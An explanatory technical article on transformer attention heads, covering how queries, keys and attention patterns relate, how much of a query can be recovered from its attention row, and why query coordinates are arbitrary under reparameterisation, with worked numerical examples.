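# Attention patterns and query vectors: which shows what context a transformer uses

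## What are queries, keys and attention patterns?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, by keeping one vector for each position and moving information between those vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it later became the standard architecture for large language models. Attention layers move the information, and each layer contains many small units called attention heads. At every position, a head compares a query vector computed at that position with a key vector at each position it can read from. These comparisons produce a set of weights over the readable positions, which is the head's attention pattern.

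A researcher who wants to know what context a model used for a prediction can record a head's attention pattern or its query. The attention pattern is a row of numbers that sum to one, and it is easy to plot over the text. The query is a list of perhaps 128 numbers with no labels. Which one to record depends on what the researcher wants to find out, because the head computes the query first and then uses it to compute the attention pattern.

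### One attention head, step by step

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), feed-forward networks that work on one position at a time. Every layer reads the vector at a position and adds its result to it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. We write x_i for the residual stream at position i at the point where the attention head reads it.

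In GPT-3, x_i has 12,288 coordinates, according to the annotated code in Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*. By the middle of the network, x_i holds much more than the identity of the token at position i, because earlier heads have added information from other positions.

Real models also rescale x_i before each layer uses it, and some add constant terms. The usual formulas leave both out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) justify this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by arguing that one can fold these operations into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scale factor.

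Each head has four learned matrices. Three of them project the residual stream down to much shorter vectors:

q_i = W_Q x_i (the query), k_j = W_K x_j (the key), v_j = W_V x_j (the value)

The query represents the information relevant to the current position, the key represents the features of position j that are matched against the query, and the value represents the information that the head copies from j. The head dimension, d_head, is the number of coordinates in a query or key. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer with a d_head of 64, while GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer with a d_head of 128.

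The head then computes an attention score for each pair of positions, the scaled dot product of query and key:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head

The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. It is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions. The division keeps scores in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues considered a query and a key whose coordinates are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Their dot product has variance d_head, so with 128 coordinates a typical score would be around 11 in size without the division, and around 1 with it. They suspected that very large scores push the next step into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which slows learning.

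A language model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens. The causal mask enforces this by setting the score s_ij to minus infinity whenever j comes after i, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Some implementations, including the code in Made of Bugs, get the same result by looping over only the visible positions and never computing the other scores.

Softmax turns the remaining scores into weights:

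A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im), where m runs over the visible positions

Exponentiation makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights in a row sum to one. The full table A is the attention pattern. Row i gives the weights from query position i over everything visible to it. The head uses that row to average the values, and its fourth matrix projects the average back up to the size of the residual stream:

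r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, h_i = W_O r_i

The model adds h_i to the residual stream at position i, along with the outputs of the other heads in the layer. Many presentations instead stack the vectors r_i from all heads and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent, so a researcher can study one head by itself.

Among these formulas, the query appears only in the one for the scores. No step in the head uses q_i after softmax has produced row i, so the query can affect the head's output only through that row.

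### A worked example

For example, a head with d_head = 4 at the third position of a text can attend to three positions. Its query there is q = (4, 2, 6, 0). Each score is half the dot product of q with a key, since √4 = 2.

| Position | Key | q · k | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

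The exponentials add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The head's result is 0.665 v1 + 0.245 v2 + 0.090 v3, which W_O maps back into the residual stream. Position 3 receives 9% of the weight even though its key is all zeros, because softmax gives every visible position a positive weight. Without the division by 2, the scores would be 4, 2 and 0, and the weights would be about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, much more concentrated on position 1. The query's largest coordinate, the 6, doesn't affect the pattern because every key has a zero in that coordinate.

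### The QK and OV circuits

Queries and keys are intermediate quantities, and it is possible to write the head without them. Substituting their definitions into the score gives

s_ij = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j / √d_head

where T marks a transpose. Elhage and colleagues write the whole pattern in this way, as A = softmax(x^T W_Q^T W_K x), with the scaling constant left out, and point out that the formula does not refer to keys or queries at all. The same substitution works for the output:

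h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

Their names for the two halves, the QK circuit and the OV circuit, are now common. The QK circuit, which the matrix W_Q^T W_K summarises, determines where the head attends. It takes the residual streams at two positions and returns a single number, the score before scaling. The OV circuit, W_O W_V, determines what the head copies. It takes the residual stream at one attended position and returns the vector that the head would write if it gave that position all its weight.

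To show that one can think about the circuits separately, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once to record every head's attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In the attention-only models they studied, which have no MLPs, the next-token scores (logits) then become a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity is in computing the attention patterns, which determine where each head reads.

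The separation also causes errors in very small models. Suppose one head in a one-layer model attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the probability of "mind", as in "keep in mind". Suppose it also attends from "at" back to "keep" and raises the probability of "bay", as in "keep at bay". The QK circuit's output depends on "keep" together with "in" or "at", but the OV circuit's output depends only on "keep". So the head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues report that they often observed mistakes of this type.

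Attention can be computed without queries, but models use them because they greatly reduce the number of multiplications. Made of Bugs counts these for a head with n positions. The ordinary version needs 2 d_head n (2 d_model + n), where d_model is the length of the residual stream vector, and the version without queries and keys needs 2 d_head n (2 d_model n). At GPT-3's size and its context of 2,048 tokens, the second figure is about 1,900 times the first. The ordinary version does the large matrix multiplications once per position, and then needs only a small dot product for each pair of positions.

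In GPT-3, the merged matrix W_Q^T W_K has 12,288 rows and columns, but its rank is at most 128 because the query and key vectors have only 128 dimensions. The head can therefore compare positions along at most 128 independent directions. Lecture slides from ICLR, a machine learning conference, treat this limit as the only remnant of queries and keys once the matrices are merged.

### Rotary position encoding

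Apart from the mask, nothing in the formulas so far depends on word order, and a model needs some way to tell the previous token from one a hundred places back. Vaswani and colleagues added waves of different frequencies to the starting vectors. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes as a core component of modern transformers, works on the queries and keys instead. It groups the coordinates of a query or key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the common implementation, the first pair turns by one radian per position and each later pair turns more slowly. The rotation leaves the length of the vector unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes. *Rotary Embeddings*,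 a blog post from the open research group EleutherAI, explains that moving a query and a key along the text by the same amount rotates both equally, so the angle between them and their dot product stay the same. The same pre-rotation query and key therefore get the same score at positions 10 and 7 as at positions 110 and 107. If R_i is the rotation for position i, the unscaled score becomes x_i^T W_Q^T R_(j−i) W_K x_j, in which the rotation depends only on the difference between the positions. A head with RoPE therefore has a slightly different QK matrix for every distance, and W_Q^T W_K alone no longer describes it fully. The values stay unrotated, so the OV circuit is the same at every distance. The worked example still applies if its vectors are read as queries and keys after rotation, since softmax and the steps after it are unchanged.

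### Where a head reads, why, and with what effect

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", and an attention head at the last position puts 0.665 of its attention weight on the final token of "Colosseum". Asking what context the model used could then mean three different things.

One question is where the head reads. The head's row of the attention pattern shows this completely, with 0.665 on one token and the rest spread over the others. Recording the query as well would add nothing, since the row already contains everything the query contributed to the output.

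The attention pattern also doesn't show why the head gives "Colosseum" a weight of 0.665. The score behind that weight came from a match between something in the residual stream at the last position and something in the residual stream at "Colosseum". Perhaps the last position held information that a place was needed and the key marked a landmark, or perhaps the head gives high scores to capitalised nouns or to tokens at a certain distance. These mechanisms can produce the same row of the attention pattern on this prompt and different rows on another. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at the query and the key, or at the parts of the residual stream from which the head computed them.

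The third question is whether what the head read affected the output. A large weight does not settle this, because the value at "Colosseum" might be small, or later layers might not use what the head wrote. The query does not settle it either, because it affects the output only through the pattern. The pattern shows where a head reads, and the query and keys together show why. Measuring the effect on the output requires an experiment that changes something inside the model.

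The standard experiment is activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another run and measures the change in the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it with two prompts that differ in one fact, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the model's internal values from the Louvre prompt, then copies one of them into a run on the Colosseum prompt. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied value carried information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the model holds that information. The experiment can detect only information that differs between the prompts. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, for example, would find where the model stores the language but not where it stores the landmark.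 Copying a value from a run with the correct behaviour into a run without it tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the original value was necessary. The two tests can disagree when either of two heads can supply an answer, because corrupting one of them changes nothing, although restoring either one in a corrupted run is enough.

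The same method works on the parts of a single head. Replacing the value at "Colosseum" changes what the head copies without changing the pattern. Replacing the query at the last position changes one row of the pattern and none of the head's values. The researcher could get exactly the same output by keeping the original query and writing the new row directly into the pattern.

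## How much of the query survives in the attention pattern?

An attention head uses its query only to compute scores, so writing a new row into the pattern can have the same effect as replacing the query. For a given text, the row therefore captures the query's entire effect. It is rarely enough to recover the query itself, because many different queries give the same row on one text but can give different rows on another.

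### The query acts only through its row

If a researcher changes q_i but leaves the values alone and replaces the resulting attention row with the original one, the head writes the same h_i into the residual stream and the model makes the same prediction. The head's outputs at other positions don't change either, because each position has its own query.

Sometimes the row stays the same when the query changes, even without any overwriting. In the worked example, every key has a zero in the third coordinate, so changing the query from (4, 2, 6, 0) to (4, 2, −6, 0) leaves the weights at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and doesn't change the head's output.

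The argument does not extend to changes in x_i, the residual stream from which the head computes the query. x_i also feeds the key and value at position i, the other heads in the layer and the running sum passed to later layers, so changing it can change the output even if the row stays the same. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses this difference in activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction, for example towards truthful answers. Adding a vector to the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together, whereas adding a vector r to a head's queries with strength λ directly changes only the scores, each s_ij by λ (r · k_j) / √d_head.

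Their experiments also show that the argument applies to trained models. For each head, they collected keys from a set of reasoning, maths and instruction-following texts, found the directions in which those keys varied most, and removed these directions from the steering vector, which left it less able to change the pattern. Removing directions that accounted for as little as 20% of the variance in the keys eliminated most of the steering effect on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answering, while performance on other tasks recovered. Steering through the query must fail if the pattern stays exactly the same. The experiment shows that, in these models, steering also depended heavily on the few directions in which keys differ most.

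The same reasoning applies to whole heads. In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) study how much of an attention layer an outsider can reconstruct from its outputs alone. Two heads with the same merged query-key matrix have identical patterns on every text, even if their separate query and key matrices differ. The layer's output then depends only on the sum of what the two heads copy, so no input can separate their contributions. Kim and Kim therefore count them as a single head.

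### From weights back to score differences

Softmax is almost reversible. For one fixed query q, let A_j be the weight on position j and s_j the score. Every weight in the row is exp(s_j) divided by the same total, so the total cancels when one weight is divided by another:

A_j / A_m = exp(s_j) / exp(s_m) = exp(s_j − s_m)

Taking logarithms and inserting the definition of the score gives

log(A_j / A_m) = s_j − s_m = q · (k_j − k_m) / √d_head

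In the worked example, the weights on positions 1 and 3 are 0.665 and 0.090. The natural logarithm of their ratio, 7.39, is 2.00, the difference between their scores of 2 and 0.

Several papers contain versions of this result. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, recover the scores in a row as the logarithms of the weights plus one unknown constant. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, removes the constant by subtracting the row's average, and shows that the centred scores equal the centred log weights. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) includes a theorem that score differences fully determine attention. In exact arithmetic, converting scores to weights therefore loses one number per row, the overall level of the scores.

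### From score differences back to the query

Going from score differences to the query takes one more step, which these papers don't include. We derive it ourselves here, using only linear algebra.

If the researcher also has the keys, each log ratio is a linear equation in the unknown q. With n visible positions, it is enough to compare positions 2 to n with position 1, because every other comparison is a difference between two of these. Let D be the matrix whose rows are the key differences k_j − k_1, and let ℓ be the list of log ratios log(A_j / A_1). Then

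D q = √d_head ℓ

If a query solves this equation, so does that query plus any vector u with D u = 0, which means any u perpendicular to all the key differences. The pattern and the keys together therefore determine only the component of the query that lies in the span of the key differences, which is the set of vectors made by adding and scaling them. Luo and colleagues prove an equivalent statement for steering: adding a vector to a query leaves the pattern unchanged if and only if the vector is perpendicular to the difference between each key and the mean key.

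Recovering the whole query requires differences between keys that span all d_head dimensions. Since n positions give at most n − 1 independent differences, the attention pattern must cover at least d_head + 1 positions. Even that many may not be enough, because ten tokens with the same key contribute no more than one.

With a head dimension of 128, the pattern for a query that attends to 5 positions therefore constrains at most 4 of the query's dimensions and leaves at least 124 undetermined. "The Colosseum is in the city of" is ten tokens if "Colosseum" takes four, as it does in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and every other word takes one, so the pattern at the last position constrains at most 9 dimensions. At the first position of any text, the pattern is a single weight of 1 whatever the query is. Under a causal mask, no position before the 129th can meet the condition for full recovery.

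In the worked example, comparing positions 1 and 2 with position 3 gives

q_1 / 2 = log(0.665 / 0.090) = 2.00 and q_2 / 2 = log(0.245 / 0.090) = 1.00

so the first two coordinates are 4 and 2. The third and fourth could be anything. A standard solver would return the shortest query that fits, (4, 2, 0, 0), and would miss the true query's largest coordinate.

The closest published procedure, from Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues' *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), recovers the parameters of a single attention head from its outputs, rather than a query vector from an attention pattern. ("Queries" in the title means inputs submitted to the model.) They first submit single tokens to learn what the head copies, since a lone token always gets a weight of 1. They then submit pairs of tokens and calculate the two weights from the output. The log of the ratio between those weights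 gives a linear equation in the entries of the merged query-key matrix, and enough independent pairs determine the whole matrix. The number of inputs needed grows with the square of the model's width. They invert softmax in the same way as above, but they can choose inputs that give independent equations, whereas a researcher studying one query on one text has to work with the keys that text provides.

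*Unmasking Transformers* (Deng, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for recovering a model's input from its output and "attention weights". The paper uses that term for the merged query-key parameters, so its result does not concern recovery from an attention pattern.

### What the missing component can do

The part of the query that the pattern leaves open has no effect on the present text. It can have a large effect on a text with different keys. Suppose the example text had one more token before the query's position, with the key (0, 0, 1, 0), and suppose the query and the other keys stayed the same. The original query and the version with −6 in its third coordinate would now have very different patterns:

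| Key | Weight with q = (4, 2, 6, 0) | Weight with q = (4, 2, −6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.237 | 0.662 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.087 | 0.244 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.032 | 0.090 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0), added | 0.644 | 0.004 |

The added token scores 3 with one query and −3 with the other, so it receives most of the attention in the first case and almost none in the second. The two queries had identical attention rows before the token was added.

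The old row is still informative in the new context. The first key still gets 2.72 times the weight of the second with either query, because adding a token changes the total in the softmax formula but leaves the ratios between the other weights alone. A researcher could also use the old row and the keys to predict the weight on some tokens that were never in the text. For example, if the added key were (1, 1, 0, 0), its score would be 3 with both queries. Since this key is the sum of the first two keys and the third key is zero, the new token's weight relative to position 3 is the product of two ratios from the old row, 7.389 × 2.718 = 20.09, which gives it a weight of 0.644.

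A query's attention row and the old keys predict how strongly the query would attend to a new token if the difference between the new key and an old one lies in the span of the differences between old keys. If part of that difference lies outside the span, the prediction also requires the query's component along that part. A short prompt has few keys, so many directions lie outside the span. Experiments that move a saved query into another context use the query's components in these directions.

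### The common offset

Softmax discards the overall level of the scores. Suppose each of the three keys in the original example had a 1 in its third coordinate instead of a 0. With q = (4, 2, 6, 0), the scores would rise from 2, 1 and 0 to 5, 4 and 3. With q = (4, 2, −6, 0), they would fall to −1, −2 and −3. The weights would be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 in both cases. The query's third coordinate still has no effect on the pattern, because it is multiplied by the same number in every key and so shifts all the scores equally.

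Some models add an offset of this kind to every key, as a constant vector called a bias. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) shows that the key bias has no effect in standard attention, because it adds the same amount to all of a query's scores. This result does not hold for a model that adds the bias before applying rotary encoding. The rotation turns the bias by a different angle at each position, so it no longer adds the same amount to every score.

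Keys can share a large common component in practice. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) compares the length of the mean key with the average length of individual keys in vision transformers, which process images. Over 5,000 images, the ratio was about 0.5 in a pretrained model and about 0.07 in a randomly initialised one. Shifting every key by the same vector does not change the output of softmax attention, but it does affect the mechanism that the paper uses in its place, and training was unstable until the keys were centred. *WildCat* (2026), a method for approximating attention more efficiently, subtracts the mean key first, a step that does not change the output of exact attention.

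Predicting the head's output therefore doesn't require the offset. Recovering the raw scores does, for instance to see whether a query matched every key strongly or every key weakly. Lee points out that a query with a large norm can produce high scores on all tokens, including irrelevant ones, so a high raw score is weak evidence of a specific match. If the key differences span all d_head dimensions, a researcher can recover the offset by solving for the full query and computing the raw scores from it.

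### Rounding and saturation

So far we have assumed that the weights are exact and positive, which means every log ratio exists. But computers and published tables round the weights, and rounding loses the most information about the query when a row is saturated, meaning one weight is close to 1 and the rest close to 0.

Suppose a head attends to two positions, with weights of 0.999 and 0.001 after rounding to three decimals. The true larger weight could be anywhere between 0.9985 and 0.9995, so the score difference could be anywhere between 6.5 and 7.6. The same rounding of two weights near 0.5 would shift the difference by only about 0.002. If the worked example's query were ten times longer, its scores would be 20, 10 and 0, and its weights would round to 1.000, 0.000 and 0.000, which would show only that position 1 scored much higher than the others.

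Floating-point numbers cope better, because they store small values with about the same relative precision as large ones. They still have limits, which we calculated from the definitions of the formats:

- 16-bit half precision rounds any weight below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero. This happens when a score is more than about 17 below the top score in a saturated row. In the example with the longer query, half precision would keep the second weight, 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, and lose the third, 2 × 10⁻⁹.
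- bfloat16, another 16-bit format, has a much wider range and would keep both small weights. It stores each number with an error of up to 0.4%, so the log ratio of two weights can be off by about 0.008. With d_head = 128, that is an error of up to 0.09 in q · (k_j − k_m).
- 32-bit single precision keeps full accuracy until the gap in scores exceeds about 87.

How often real heads come near these limits depends on the model and the text, but long rows with many small weights are common. In the texts Luo and colleagues examined, which averaged about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens accounted for 80% of the attention. The other 220 or so shared the remaining 20%, an average of about 0.0009 each, so a table with three decimals would record many of them as 0.001 or 0.000. Lee plots one head of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, in which the first token's score is on average 6.1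 above the mean of its row. A token with an average score gets roughly 1/450 of the first token's weight. Half precision can easily store that ratio, but a colour plot would hardly show it.

Bhattamishra and colleagues face the same instability when they invert softmax, and note that even tiny noise in the outputs can change the answer significantly. They solve the problem by scaling their inputs so that the two scores never differ by more than 0.5. Both weights then stay between about 0.38 and 0.62, and an error in a weight grows at most fivefold when they convert it into a score difference. A researcher reading patterns from ordinary text can't limit the score difference this way, but can avoid the problem by recording the scores before softmax.

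Accurate score differences may still give a poor estimate of the query. If the keys barely differ along some direction, even a large query component in that direction produces only small score differences. Recovering that component means dividing by the small key differences, which magnifies any error. The condition number of the key matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, limits how much a relative error can grow. Lee measured median condition numbers between 20 and 570 at contexts of 256 to 1,024 tokens. For GPT-2, the median fell from 49 at 256 tokens to 24 at 1,024, so longer texts helped. With a condition number of 570, a 0.1% error in the log ratios could at worst become a 57% error in the query. With a condition number of 24, it could become a 2.4% error. These figures are rough guides because Lee measured the keys themselves, while recovery uses their differences.

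Lee also argues that well-trained models use every dimension of their key space, whereas Luo and colleagues describe the centred keys of each head as low-rank. Both can be true if the keys vary in every direction but only very slightly in most of them. With a condition number of 49, the keys' sum of squares along the weakest direction is about 1/2,400 of that along the strongest. Lee's results on scores are consistent with this, since twenty components capture 98% of the variance in a head's centred scores at 256 tokens and 96% at 512 to 1,024 tokens. So in practice, a long text can have the required d_head + 1 positions and still give a reliable estimate of only a few dozen dimensions of the query, or fewer.

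Kim and Kim study how to recover a model's parameters from its outputs, and they treat exact and numerical recovery separately. Their proof assumes exact real arithmetic, while their implementation solves its linear systems at higher than ordinary floating-point precision. They show that, under certain conditions, the error in the recovered parameters is at most a constant times the error in the outputs. That constant depends on the model and the chosen inputs, and a two-head example shows that it can be arbitrarily large.

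### Without the keys

All of this assumes that the researcher has the keys as well as the pattern. A pattern by itself says almost nothing about the query. Take any row of positive weights and any query other than zero, and give each position the key

k_j = √d_head log(A_j) q / |q|²

where |q| is the length of q. The score at position j is then exactly log(A_j), and softmax returns the row. So for every nonzero query there is a set of keys that produces the observed pattern, and the pattern alone can't rule any of them out.

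A researcher who has the keys can recover the query from the attention pattern, but this is seldom sensible, because anyone who can record the keys can nearly always record the query in the same run. Recording the query directly avoids rounding problems and doesn't require a minimum text length. It also adds little data. At a head dimension of 128, the keys for a 1,000-token context take 128,000 numbers per head, and the query at the position of interest takes another 128. The recovered vector would also be in the head's own query coordinates, which are partly arbitrary, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) explains.

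### From the output back to the pattern

Information can also be lost between the pattern and the head's output. If positions 1 and 2 in the worked example had the same value vector, any split of their combined weight of 0.910 would produce the same output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) shows that this ambiguity is general in long texts, where the output no longer determines the weights once there are more tokens than the value vectors have independent directions.

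Bhardwaj and colleagues object that this analysis leaves out how the head computes its weights. A head can't produce every possible pattern, because its scores are dot products of queries and keys with only d_head dimensions, so the score matrix has rank at most d_head. They trained a one-layer transformer with 64-dimensional keys and values to classify film reviews, and took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they constructed 1,000 alternative patterns that would leave the head's output unchanged. All of them required a score matrix of rank greater than 64, so many of the patterns that fit an output are impossible for the head that produced it. The alternatives were constructed at random, however, so the test doesn't rule out others that the head could produce.

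## Why is a query vector hard to read on its own?

Recording the query directly keeps information that would be lost by inferring it from the attention pattern, but the result is 64 or 128 numbers whose values are partly arbitrary. Researchers can change a model's weights so that every query and key changes but every attention pattern and output stays the same. Two copies of a model can therefore behave identically and still lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about how similar two queries are.

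### Different queries, identical scores

A head's scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q^T W_K. Take any invertible matrix Λ with d_head rows and columns, and replace

W_Q → Λ W_Q, W_K → Λ^(−T) W_K

where Λ^(−T) is the transpose of the inverse of Λ. Every query q becomes Λq and every key k becomes Λ^(−T) k. Their dot product is

(Λq) · (Λ^(−T) k) = q^T Λ^T Λ^(−T) k = q · k

so no score changes. A change of weights that alters internal coordinates but leaves every output the same is called a reparameterisation. If the head adds constant biases to its queries and keys, the biases need the same treatment, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) sets out.

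For example, let Λ be the diagonal matrix diag(10, 1, 1, 1). Applying it multiplies the first row of W_Q by 10 and divides the first row of W_K by 10. Suppose the head from the worked example computes the query (4, 2, 6, 0) on one text and (4, −2, −6, 0) on another, with the same keys in both.

| | Original weights | Rewritten weights |
|---|---|---|
| First query | (4, 2, 6, 0) | (40, 2, 6, 0) |
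| Second query | (4, −2, −6, 0) | (40, −2, −6, 0) |
| Key at position 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Key at position 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Key at position 3 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Scores of first query | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Scores of second query | 2, −1, 0 | 2, −1, 0 |
| Cosine between the queries | −0.43 | 0.95 |

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Judging by the cosine, a researcher would conclude that the two queries are rather opposed with the original weights and nearly the same with the rewritten weights, even though the model's outputs are identical.

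Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts how much freedom Λ provides. Λ has d_head² entries, which is a small share of a head's query and key weights when a model has many heads. In GPT-3, Λ accounts for 16,384 of each head's roughly 3.1 million such weights, or 0.5%, but it can still change every coordinate of every query.

Applying these matrices is also essentially the only way to change a head's queries and keys without changing what the layer computes. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, cite a theorem that two attention layers without rotary encoding that compute the same function can differ only by a matrix like Λ in each head, a similar change to the value and output matrices, and the order of the heads. The theorem requires that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads have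 the same merged query-key matrix. Almost all choices of weights meet these conditions.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested the simplest version on trained models by multiplying a head's query weights by a number c and dividing its key weights by c. Kim also applied the matching change to values and outputs. The models included text classifiers, an image classifier, two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama-style model with 1.1 billion parameters. None of the classifiers' predicted labels changed. Among the language models, GPT-2-large changed the most, with a different most likely next token in 0.05% of cases because of rounding error.

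Measurements that depend on the coordinates did change. Kim ranked heads by the size of their gradients, a common way to decide which heads to remove from a model. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, a median of only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three after the rewrite. In the worst case, a classifier made the same predictions under both sets of weights, but removing the 22 lowest-ranked heads left it with 50.92% accuracy under one set and 94.84% under the other. When Kim instead ranked heads by how much the output changed without them, the top three stayed the same in all 66 tests.

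### Cosines, lengths and principal components

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, a September 2026 paper by Yao, Li and Liu, turns this into a general rule. If changing a model's weights can alter a quantity without changing the function the model computes, that quantity is a property of the particular weights used to express the function, not of the function itself.

In attention without rotary encoding, cosines between queries fail this test. Given two queries that don't lie on the same line, we can choose Λ to map them to any other such pair, so their cosine can take any value strictly between −1 and 1 without changing the model's behaviour. Lengths also fail, because multiplying all queries by 10 and dividing all keys by 10 changes every length but no score. Replacing the dot product between queries with another fixed inner product doesn't help, because that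 would also change under some Λ.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, has the same problem. Suppose a head's queries vary equally and independently in four coordinates, so each accounts for 25% of the variance. After the rewrite with diag(10, 1, 1, 1), the first coordinate accounts for 100/103 of the variance, or about 97%. A plot of the queries would show one dominant direction, which the researcher might try to interpret.

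Some facts about query vectors stay the same when the basis changes. Equal queries remain equal, and a query that is the sum of two others remains their sum. The number of independent directions in a set of queries also stays the same. Yao, Li and Liu show that any statement about the scores remains true as well, because the scores don't change.

### The KeyDiff example

Keys have the same problem as queries. A language model generating text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the text, and a device with little memory has to discard some entries. *KeyDiff* (Park, Jones and colleagues, 2025) chooses which entries to discard using only the keys. The paper reports that keys with a low average cosine similarity to the other keys tend to receive high attention weights, whatever the query. The method therefore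 discards the keys most similar to the rest.

The rule works well. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, two Llama models lost at most 0.04% accuracy when the cache had room for about 8,000 tokens, and about 1.5% when it had room for about 6,000. Yao, Li and Liu don't dispute these results, but they object to the explanation, which relies on cosines, lengths and principal components of keys. Rewriting the weights without changing the function the full model computes would change all of these, and could change which tokens the rule discards.

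Suppose, for example, that a cache holds three keys and has room for two. The rewrite with diag(10, 1, 1, 1) divides the first coordinate of each key by 10.

| Key | Average cosine to the other two, original weights | Average cosine to the other two, rewritten weights |
|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| B = (5, 0, 1, 0) | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| C = (1, 2, 2, 0) | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The rule discards A under the original weights and C under the rewritten ones. From then on, the two copies of the model attend to different tokens and may generate different text.

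Yao, Li and Liu also derive a measure of similarity between keys that avoids this. Two keys are interchangeable if swapping one for the other hardly changes the scores, so they define

d(k_1, k_2)² = (k_1 − k_2)^T Ω (k_1 − k_2)

where Ω is the average of qq^T over the queries that the head actually computes. This is the average squared change in q · k when k_2 replaces k_1. Under the rewrite, Ω changes in exactly the way needed to cancel the change in the keys. If the head's queries spread evenly in all directions, d is proportional to ordinary distance, which ranks pairs of keys of equal length in the same order as the cosine does. KeyDiff's cosines would then be a reasonable stand-in. The drawback is that d requires information about the queries, whereas KeyDiff needs only the keys already in the cache.

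### What rotary encoding leaves

Rotary encoding rules out most choices of Λ because it inserts a rotation between W_Q^T and W_K, with angles that depend on the distance between the two tokens. Λ cancels at every distance only if applying it before the rotation gives the same result as applying it after. The matrix diag(10, 1, 1, 1) is no longer allowed because it stretches a single coordinate, and stretching a plane horizontally before turning it by 90 degrees gives a different result from stretching it horizontally afterwards.

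Each of RoPE's two-dimensional planes can still be rotated and scaled separately. Tran and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this is the only freedom left in the queries and keys. A head of dimension 128 has 64 planes, each with one angle and one scale factor, so there are 128 free numbers instead of 16,384.

This is still enough to make cosines unreliable. If the first two coordinates in the example form one plane and the last two form another, scaling only the first plane by 10 turns the queries into (40, 20, 6, 0) and (40, −20, −6, 0) and changes their cosine from −0.43 to 0.57. Applying the same kind of rewrite to the three keys above would make KeyDiff discard B.

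With RoPE, two queries can still be compared within each plane, because rotating or scaling a plane doesn't change the cosine between their components in it. In the first plane, the two queries have components (4, 2) and (4, −2), with a cosine of 0.6. In the second, they have (6, 0) and (−6, 0), with a cosine of −1. Scaling a plane does change its weight in the overall cosine, which can therefore take any value between −1 and 0.6. A researcher can report the angle in each plane, but combining the angles into one number requires a choice of weights that the model's function doesn't determine.

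### Shared keys and normalised queries

In grouped-query attention, several heads compute their own queries but share one set of keys and values. All the heads in a group must then use the same Λ, because their shared keys can compensate for only one. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) confirms that the simple rescaling by c and 1/c, with one factor per group, stays exact in models that combine RoPE with shared keys. Morrow gives counts for Llama-2-70B, which has 64 heads in each layer but only 8 sets of keys. Sharing keys alone would reduce the free numbers per layer from 1,048,576 to 131,072. With RoPE as well, Morrow's formula gives 1,024.

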